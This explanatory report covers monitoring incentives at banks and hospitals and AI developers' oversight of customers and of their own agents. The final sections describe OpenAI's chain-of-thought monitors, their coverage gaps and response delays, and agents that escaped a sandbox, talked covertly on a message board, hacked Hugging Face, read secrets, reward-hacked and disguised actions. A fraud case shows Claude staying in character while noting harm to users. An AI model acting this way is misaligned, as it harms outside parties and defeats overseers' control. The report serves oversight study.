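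The other main remedy is the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. It stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what standard weights would give. The European Union is phasing it in, from 50 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2026 and the full 72.5 per cent in 2030. American regulators were still revising their version of the rules in March 2026, when they proposed changes to capital requirements for banks of all sizes on the 19th, according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's blog.

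Even the full floor would let banks reduce their capital requirements considerably through low estimates. In the German study, loans had an average weight of 49 per cent under the model-based approach and 61.6 per cent under the standard one. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the models cut the requirement to about 80 per cent of the standard one, which the floor would allow. A bank that reaches the floor cannot reduce its requirement further by lowering its estimates, so it has less reason to distort them. But it also gets no capital relief for choosing a safer borrower over a riskier one with the same standard weight.

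## Hospitals checking the AI they use

Regulators require banks to measure their risks, but American hospitals mostly decide for themselves how closely to check their AI. Much of this AI is predictive, meaning it uses patients' records to estimate the chance of a future event such as a fall, a missed appointment or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A model can work well where its developer tested it and badly elsewhere. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a sepsis model from Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, performed far worse than advertised when outsiders tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would have rated the first as the higher risk only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

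### What a check involves

A hospital tests accuracy by comparing a model's predictions with what happened to its own patients. It tests for bias by checking whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. Because patients, treatments and record-keeping change, it has to keep monitoring the model after introducing it.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes how Stanford's hospital tested two models that predict whether a patient will die within a year. Doctors use the predictions to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for treatment. Epic supplied one model and Stanford built the other. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within the year.

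On the general wards, Epic's model flagged 20 per cent of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, while Stanford's flagged 69 per cent. The gap was partly due to the team running Epic's model at the higher of its two preset thresholds. But a hospital using Epic's model at that setting would have missed most of the patients it wanted to find. The doctors agreed with 76 per cent of the flags from Epic's model and 80 per cent of those from Stanford's.

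To test for bias, the team split the same results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but the groups quickly became too small to judge. Among Hispanic or Latino patients whose records gave their race as "Other", doctors agreed with only two of the Stanford model's seven flags, which could reflect a serious fault or chance. The test also used doctors' answers as a stand-in for deaths, so if doctors misjudge the prospects of some group, it will pass a model that makes the same mistake.

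The work took an average of 115 person-hours for each of three departments, spread over eight to ten months. Analysing the data took 48 of those hours. Asking doctors for their answers and organising gifts of chocolate to encourage them to reply took 24 hours each. The team thought it could repeat the exercise in about 75 hours.

A hospital with dozens of models would have to find those hours many times over, and monitoring takes staff time for as long as the models are in use. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026) describes weekly reviews and dashboards at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin. Hospitals can save some effort by sampling. For AI that reads scans, *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) suggests reviewing cases in which the radiologist overruled the software, since experts cannot re-examine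 every scan.

Skipping the monitoring has drawbacks too. At the University of Pennsylvania, a routine check found that a model for predicting deaths had become 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss treatment wishes with patients.

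### Whom each check benefits

Accurate AI benefits the hospital as well as its patients. False alarms waste nurses' time, and a missed case of sepsis can lead to a longer stay and a lawsuit. Monitoring helps preserve these benefits as a model ages. A bias check, however, mostly benefits the patients whom the model serves badly.

A scheduling tool offered to the University of California, San Francisco's health system illustrates the difference. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the tool predicted which patients would miss appointments, using details such as their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. When both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. Better predictions would have kept the clinic fuller, so an accuracy test would have given the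 hospital little reason to worry. Its clinicians judged that the tool might harm patients, and the hospital instead offered patients who were likely to miss appointments flexible times, video visits and help with transport.

In the private-benefit model, an accuracy check mainly adds to *B*, the hospital's own gain. A bias check mainly reduces *H*, the harm to others, and may add to *E*, the hospital's legal exposure. Self-interested hospitals would therefore be expected to test accuracy first. The two checks overlap, however. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found that retraining one model on local data from Maryland and Florida made it both more accurate and less biased.

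### What hospitals report

The national figures come from an annual technology survey by the American Hospital Association. Since 2023 the association has asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own data. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the first analysis in the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They found that 65 per cent of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, and that 61 per cent of those hospitals had checked the models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

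Most hospitals had tested at least a few of their models for bias, according to a September 2025 brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. The 44 per cent counts only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, and another 29 per cent had tested some or a few.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
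| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored all or most models after introduction | not asked | 58% |
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |

Testing for accuracy was more common in both years, though its lead among hospitals that tested most of their models shrank from 19 points to 14. Few hospitals seem to have started testing in 2024. The growth came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more.

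*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost identical figures for both years, but it uses the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also counts hospitals whose models run outside the records system. Its figures for 2024 are lower, at 66 per cent for accuracy and 53 per cent each for bias and monitoring.

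Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, who has some reason to give a flattering answer. In 2024, 15 per cent of respondents did not know how many models their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21 per cent did not know how many it had tested for bias. Only about half of hospitals replied that year. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that replied less often, but this cannot correct the results if careful hospitals were more willing to reply. Robert Califf, who then headed the Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any American health system could properly validate an AI model in clinical use. Since 71 per cent of hospitals said they had tested most of their models, either Califf set a much higher standard or many of the tests were not thorough.

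*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports results from the newest survey, conducted in 2025. It found that 69 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI and 77 per cent used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recordings of consultations. The paper reports who used AI and where it came from, but not who checked it, so the latest national figures on checks are from 2024.

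### Is it self-interest?

More hospitals check their models for accuracy than for bias, which fits the idea that hospitals first check what serves their own operations. But most hospitals did not choose between the checks. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 47 per cent of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most of those models, and 33 per cent did none. The whole gap between accuracy and bias comes from the remaining fifth, which did one or two.

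Money and staff probably explain much of the divide between hospitals that check and hospitals that don't. ONC's breakdown shows how far apart they were:

| Tested all or most models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Members of hospital systems | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
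| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Independent hospitals, which cannot share specialists with sister hospitals, tested much less than hospitals in systems, and their testing rates barely changed. But resources do not explain why more hospitals test for accuracy than for bias, because the gap is only slightly wider at independent hospitals. In 2024, about three independent hospitals tested for bias for every four that tested for accuracy, compared with about four for every five among hospitals in systems.

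For-profit hospitals do not fit the self-interest account well. Operational gain should motivate them most strongly, yet they reported testing for bias as often as for accuracy. But the 2024 sample included only 222 of them, and if a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals, the figure may reflect a handful of company policies.

Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals using AI to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report checking their models than those using it for billing or outpatient follow-up. A hospital concerned only with its operations would also want to check its billing software, since errors there cost it money. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong pointed to liability and regulation instead. Hospitals have lawyers and quality staff watching clinical care, but no comparable oversight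 of software that shortens appointments or sends patients' debts to collectors sooner. Legal exposure seems to encourage monitoring here, perhaps because a missed diagnosis can come to light whether or not the hospital has tested its model. The evidence is indirect, though, because the survey asked about all of a hospital's models together, not which ones it had tested.

Bias is also harder to measure. Hospitals collect data on race and ethnicity inconsistently, and staff sometimes record it wrongly (*Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, 2025). Eight of the ten clinicians whom Lu and colleagues surveyed named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. Poor data would hold back even a hospital that wanted to test for bias, and it may be the best rival explanation for why hospitals put accuracy first. Yet the share of hospitals testing most of their models for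 bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year, and their records can hardly have improved that fast. Either poor data was less of an obstacle than it seemed, or some hospitals settled for easy tests, which the survey would count the same as careful audits.

New rules may have contributed to the growth. Between the two surveys, the federal health department issued a rule requiring records vendors to give customers information for evaluating AI tools. Nong believes such rules encourage testing. But nearly all the growth came from customers of Epic, the leading vendor. A rule covering every certified vendor should have affected other vendors' customers too, unless Epic responded faster or its customers, many of them in large systems, were better able to use the information.

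Operational interest may still partly explain why hospitals check accuracy more often than bias, but bias is also hard to measure, and the survey doesn't show how much each factor matters. Whether a hospital checks its models at all seems to depend more on its staff, money and vendor.

### Why builders check more than buyers

In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, and half had developed some themselves. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built models were more likely to test them, probably because building and testing take similar skills.

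Builders also have easier access to the evidence. Stanford stored its own model's daily predictions, so Lu and colleagues could match each one to the date of a doctor's answer. They could not retrieve Epic's past predictions, so they relied on a single day's scores for each department, which an employee with special access extracted.

A builder can also retrain a faulty model. A buyer can change the threshold, complain or switch the model off, but moving to another vendor may mean replacing the hospital's whole records system. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts that customers in this position will monitor less. Sendak told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (2024) that most American healthcare organisations depended entirely on their records vendors for technical expertise.

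Wealth explains some of the difference. In the 2025 survey, hospitals in a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models, after allowing for size, location and other characteristics. Hospitals with high profit margins were 15 points more likely to do so. Nong said in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. Poorer hospitals therefore have the most reason to test models on their own patients, but are often the least able to do it.

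Generative AI is leading more hospitals to buy AI tools. In 2025, only 29 per cent of hospitals using generative AI had developed any of their own tools, and Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" AI mostly means adapting a commercial product, for example by rewriting its instructions. Some of these buyers had little practice at checking AI. In 2024, 28 per cent of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI.

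## AI developers watching their customers: misuse, copying and calls to the police

A hospital monitors an AI model to find out whether it works. The companies that build general-purpose models also monitor their customers, looking for any who copy the model, use it to commit fraud or talk about killing people. All three break the developers' rules, but copying is the only one that mainly hurts the developers.

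Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, which are programs that score requests for signs of misuse. A classifier can block a request at once or flag it for review. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so developers also look at whole accounts, including the volume of requests and the method of payment. Human investigators take the harder cases and try to work out who is behind an account. The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

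### Copying, where the developer is the victim

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A company that distils a rival's model gets some of its abilities for much less than they cost to develop. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict this in their terms.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a harmless-looking request, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of close variants. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and detected MiniMax's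 campaign before the company released the model it was training.

By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days they cover.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
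| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures count only what Anthropic found and could attribute to someone. In June, it put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The daily average in the September figures is about two and a half times as high, so either the copying sped up or Anthropic got better at detecting it. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and says the copying shows why they are needed.

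OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller attempt to extract the reasoning that its models write while they work, which OpenAI hides from customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports a peak of 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users in late July. That count includes only requests that matched one pattern of extraction, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's totals. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

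The American government has taken the developers' side. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said distillation was the core of those companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on the country's AI development. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors and artists are suing American AI companies, saying the companies trained on their work illegally. The lawsuits may make the developers' complaint less sympathetic, but developers still have just as strong a commercial motive to watch for copying.

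The agencies advised developers to detect suspicious use, share what they learn with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects to the last idea, because a developer that suspects the wrong customer would give worse answers to someone who has no way of knowing. The mistake would do the developer little harm unless the customer found out.

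Detection seems to have improved quickly. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a copying campaign starting. Unnamed sources in the article say the tighter defences pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models.

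This helps explain why developers tell outsiders so much about copying. Anthropic shares technical evidence of distillation with rival developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and OpenAI shares its findings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An airline or a bank gains little by publishing what its monitoring finds, but if a copier can move from one AI developer to the next, each developer is safer when the others can recognise the copier. Publicity may also bring government help. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was asking for such help because export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

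Stopping copying may also benefit outsiders. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. But Anthropic would have ample reason to stop the copying even if copies kept the safeguards.

### Fraud and hacking, where strangers are the victims

In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented people chatted with at least 25,000 real ones, who paid to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired real people to appear on video calls when a user became suspicious.

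Reading one conversation at a time would not have exposed the scheme, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted in its reasoning that it was harming users, including some who had disclosed serious illness, but it stayed in character.

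The studio took money from lonely people, and Anthropic would have lost little by failing to notice. However, most of the studio's accounts belonged to networks that resell Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic already looks for such networks, partly because people trying to copy its models use them too, and says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these. Monitoring that a company does in its own interest can therefore also protect strangers. It will protect them less reliably from a fraudster who pays for a single account in a permitted country.

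Stopping hackers can also serve the developer's own interests. Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who used Claude in attacks on software companies and their customers. They also stole the keys that other businesses use to pay for AI services, and used one for about three weeks to attack more targets. A developer has good reason to protect customers from that. But Anthropic also reports disrupting an espionage operation, apparently run by the Russian state, against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had much less to gain commercially from protecting those organisations.

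Bans can also come too late to protect victims. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Findings from a later investigation may still prevent further attacks, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Neither developer publishes enough to show how much misuse it misses. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones it found and are not typical. Its separate study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 describes the behaviour only of hackers it caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes selected cases, such as romance scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded less obviously foreign. Developers may publish such reports partly because the reports make them look vigilant.

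### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, six of them at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the attack also injured about 25 people.

OpenAI had already investigated the killer's ChatGPT account. It found the account in June 2025 through "automated tools and human investigations" that look for people using its models to further violence, according to a company statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The chats described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't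 Alert Police*. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm that is pressing OpenAI to disclose what it knew, says some employees wanted to call the police but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral. It banned the account and did not contact the police until after the shooting.

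OpenAI's rule was to report a user to the police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company told 1News (2026) that it had not identified credible or imminent planning. It also argued, in a statement Edelson quotes, that reporting people too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

OpenAI was right that the attack was not "imminent", since it was almost eight months away. But people who intend violence may never type a target, a weapon and a date, so a rule that requires a plan will miss some of them. Outsiders can't judge how alarming these chats were. In late February, BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that OpenAI had not shown them to the public or the Canadian government.

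The ban helped OpenAI more than it helped anyone in Tumbler Ridge. It stopped a customer from misusing the product on that account, but it also ended the company's view of someone its staff had worried about. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her. OpenAI had recorded the danger but did not call the police before the shooting. A call might have helped other people, though whether it would have prevented the shooting is unknown.

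On 26 February OpenAI sent Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, a letter setting out its new rules. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider going to the police. Mental-health and behavioural experts help review difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI would have reported the June account under the new rules, according to AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026).

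The letter also said that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria "several months ago", which would put the change before the attack. Global News asked for the exact date but did not get one (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If the letter is right, OpenAI improved the rule without waiting for a scandal. But a review of the accounts it had already banned should then have found the shooter's under the new rule.

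OpenAI made most of its later promises under heavy pressure. Ministers had summoned its executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister had threatened legislation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, eventually apologised to the town, but the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police. The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In October OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

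Much of the case against OpenAI depends on its having noticed the account. A developer that had never looked would be harder to accuse of keeping quiet, so in the private-benefit model the lawsuit raises *E*, the exposure that monitoring creates. A company worried about that exposure could monitor less or report more, and OpenAI seems to have chosen to report more. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, and that it was working on more automated ways to intervene when a user seems fixated on violence.

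The number of referrals is hard to interpret because, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Readers could judge the number better if they knew how many accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed and what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

### The case for privacy

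Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom ten are planning an attack. A classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 10,000 innocent people. Human reviewers then dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms and keep eight of the nine real ones. The police receive 108 names, of which 100 belong to innocent people. These figures are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same problem, even with accurate software and careful reviewers.

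Many people would accept 100 needless visits to prevent eight killings, and police can first check things a software company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun. But lowering the threshold for reporting means more needless visits for each killing prevented, and a developer facing a lawsuit over one missed killer has more reason to lower it than to worry about people it reports by mistake. Someone disturbed by their own violent thoughts might also tell a chatbot because they can't face telling a person, and they may tell no one if they expect the police to hear of it.

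Monitoring exposes innocent people's work and secrets long before anyone calls the police. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its distillation inquiry also exposed people who had never knowingly dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and that the requests included companies' internal documents and live passwords. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese companies caused that breach, but Anthropic's investigators then learned what the requests contained and published descriptions of some of them.

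Anthropic argues that AI companies will gain a view of emerging threats that even governments lack, and that this could help policymakers and, in extreme cases, the police to act. A critic of surveillance could cite the same argument as a reason for concern, because customers did not sign up to be an intelligence source and can't easily tell what investigators read or why.

The privacy objection is strongest against the monitoring that most protects strangers. Developers have a commercial interest in detecting copying, and they can find much of it from the volume and timing of requests and from payment details, often without reading much of what users write at first. A threat to kill someone appears only in the user's messages, so protecting the public requires developers to read private conversations. This conflict with privacy largely disappears when a developer monitors its own AI agents.

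### Customers who want less monitoring

Some businesses buy access to a model on the condition of zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no copy of what they send or receive. A law firm working on a secret merger, for example, may want this because a hacker could steal stored conversations or a court could demand them. A developer that refuses may lose the contract to one that agrees. In the private-benefit model, a lost sale adds to *C*, the cost of monitoring.

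Classifiers can still check requests as they arrive under such an arrangement, but investigators can't go back later to compare a month of them. That can matter a lot, as in the dating-app case, where no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention among the problems it encountered with state-linked biology researchers, and argues that developers will need to retain some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely. It may be right about biology, but the argument doesn't necessarily extend to every customer. A developer could require retention for the riskiest uses and exempt the law firm, though it would first have to know which customers had those uses.

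A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download can't see how people use the copies and has no accounts to ban. Many leading Chinese models are available this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and people can run them on any computer powerful enough. A hospital with its own copy can keep patients' records in the building and log everything the model does, which may give it better monitoring than a vendor would provide. But if the dating-app studio ran a downloaded model on its own machines, only the studio could monitor it.

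## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and the Hugging Face incident

Privacy and lost sales are much smaller obstacles when a developer monitors its own AI agents instead of its customers. The developer can record everything the agents do and write, and it owns the code and servers they might damage. Self-interest should therefore support this kind of monitoring better than most. Yet in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to realise that the intruders were its own agents.

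### How the monitoring works

Many AI models reason in writing before they answer or act. An agent repairing software might write that a test keeps failing, consider two possible causes, run a command, and then write about the result. This text is called the chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reviews it together with the agent's actions.

In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher described the company's monitoring system in *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything the coding agent had seen, written and done, and sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, staff saw only the interactions that appeared problematic.

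Readers of the post asked whether a scheming model would report itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern but thought the strongest models currently made the best monitors. OpenAI also checked each piece of work several times with different monitors, some of them older models.

By August OpenAI had a system with more stages, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions together. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

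If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and those teams can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI is working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

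### Why a developer wants to read the reasoning

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, training reinforces the cheating.

In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a high score. A developer that misses such cases uses computing time to train its agents to fool graders, which makes its product worse for customers, who want software that works.

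*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, explains why the company wanted an automated monitor. The only general remedy for reward hacking had been for people to review the agents' work, which was unlikely to remain practical as the work grew longer and more complex. OpenAI also says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring agents' reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring their actions and outputs alone.

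The monitoring also helps with everyday work. It caught coding agents trying to upload files to the public internet and get around restrictions. In one case an agent disguised what it was doing, and OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this. IT Brief UK reports that rewriting the instructions made such incidents less frequent but did not end them. OpenAI gets nearly all the benefit of such fixes.

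### What OpenAI monitored before July

In March the OpenAI researcher said that monitoring covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. In August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said less precisely that, before the incident, the company had monitored "a significant majority" of its internal coding use and many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The two figures may measure different things, but only the August document mentions the evaluations involved in the incident, which no chain-of-thought monitor was covering.

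OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Its accounts differ on whether that included training. The August post on pacing lists both internal coding and large training runs as priorities. The technical report on the incident, published eight days later, says monitoring had focused on coding "rather than research workloads".

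The difference matters because some of the behaviour behind the incident developed in training. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It found that as the run went on, agents probed their surroundings more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents increased. Some of this behaviour earned them higher scores. OpenAI's account is consistent with three explanations: no monitor was checking that run, a monitor was checking it but missed the trend, or somebody saw the trend and let the run continue. Each would need a different fix.

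### The warnings from May to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with hacking. Some of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use, but most came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

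| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call responders advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal server |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and rebuilt it |
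| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
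| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

OpenAI acted on the outage within a day, whereas the June alert had not stopped the test. The agents' messages to each other had done OpenAI little visible harm, but the outage took down a server that researchers needed. The Mumbai mills had likewise given more attention to stopped looms than to flawed cloth.

The response dealt mainly with the server. Responders removed the credentials the agents had been using and blocked known weaknesses, and the evaluations resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders who decided to restart them did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But other staff had information that would have made the outage look more alarming. Those who investigated the June alert had already linked the activity to a message board, and another team had seen one in May.

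The advice on 27 June may have seemed reasonable. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a hacking alert traced to ExploitGym can look like a test working as intended. FAA reviewers had also seen little reason for alarm in the flagged encounters near Washington.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

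The agents gained nothing on the test either. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. After reading the agents' reasoning, the groups concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers by cheating and mainly wanted to learn how to convince the automated scorer that they had earned them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

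### Would the monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitors it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the warning signs were largely explicit in the agents' reasoning. Several wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and some refused to take part for that reason.

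But OpenAI made the claim after investigating the incident, and for its retrospective reviews it made the monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted in response to one incident will probably do better on that incident than on the next, which may look different.

OpenAI also reports what the monitors would have caught, but not how often they would have flagged agents that were doing nothing wrong. False alarms are a particular problem in a hacking test because well-behaved agents also routinely write about breaking into systems. The claim is impressive if the monitors would have paged the security team once that week, but staff might have started to ignore the alerts if there had been 50.

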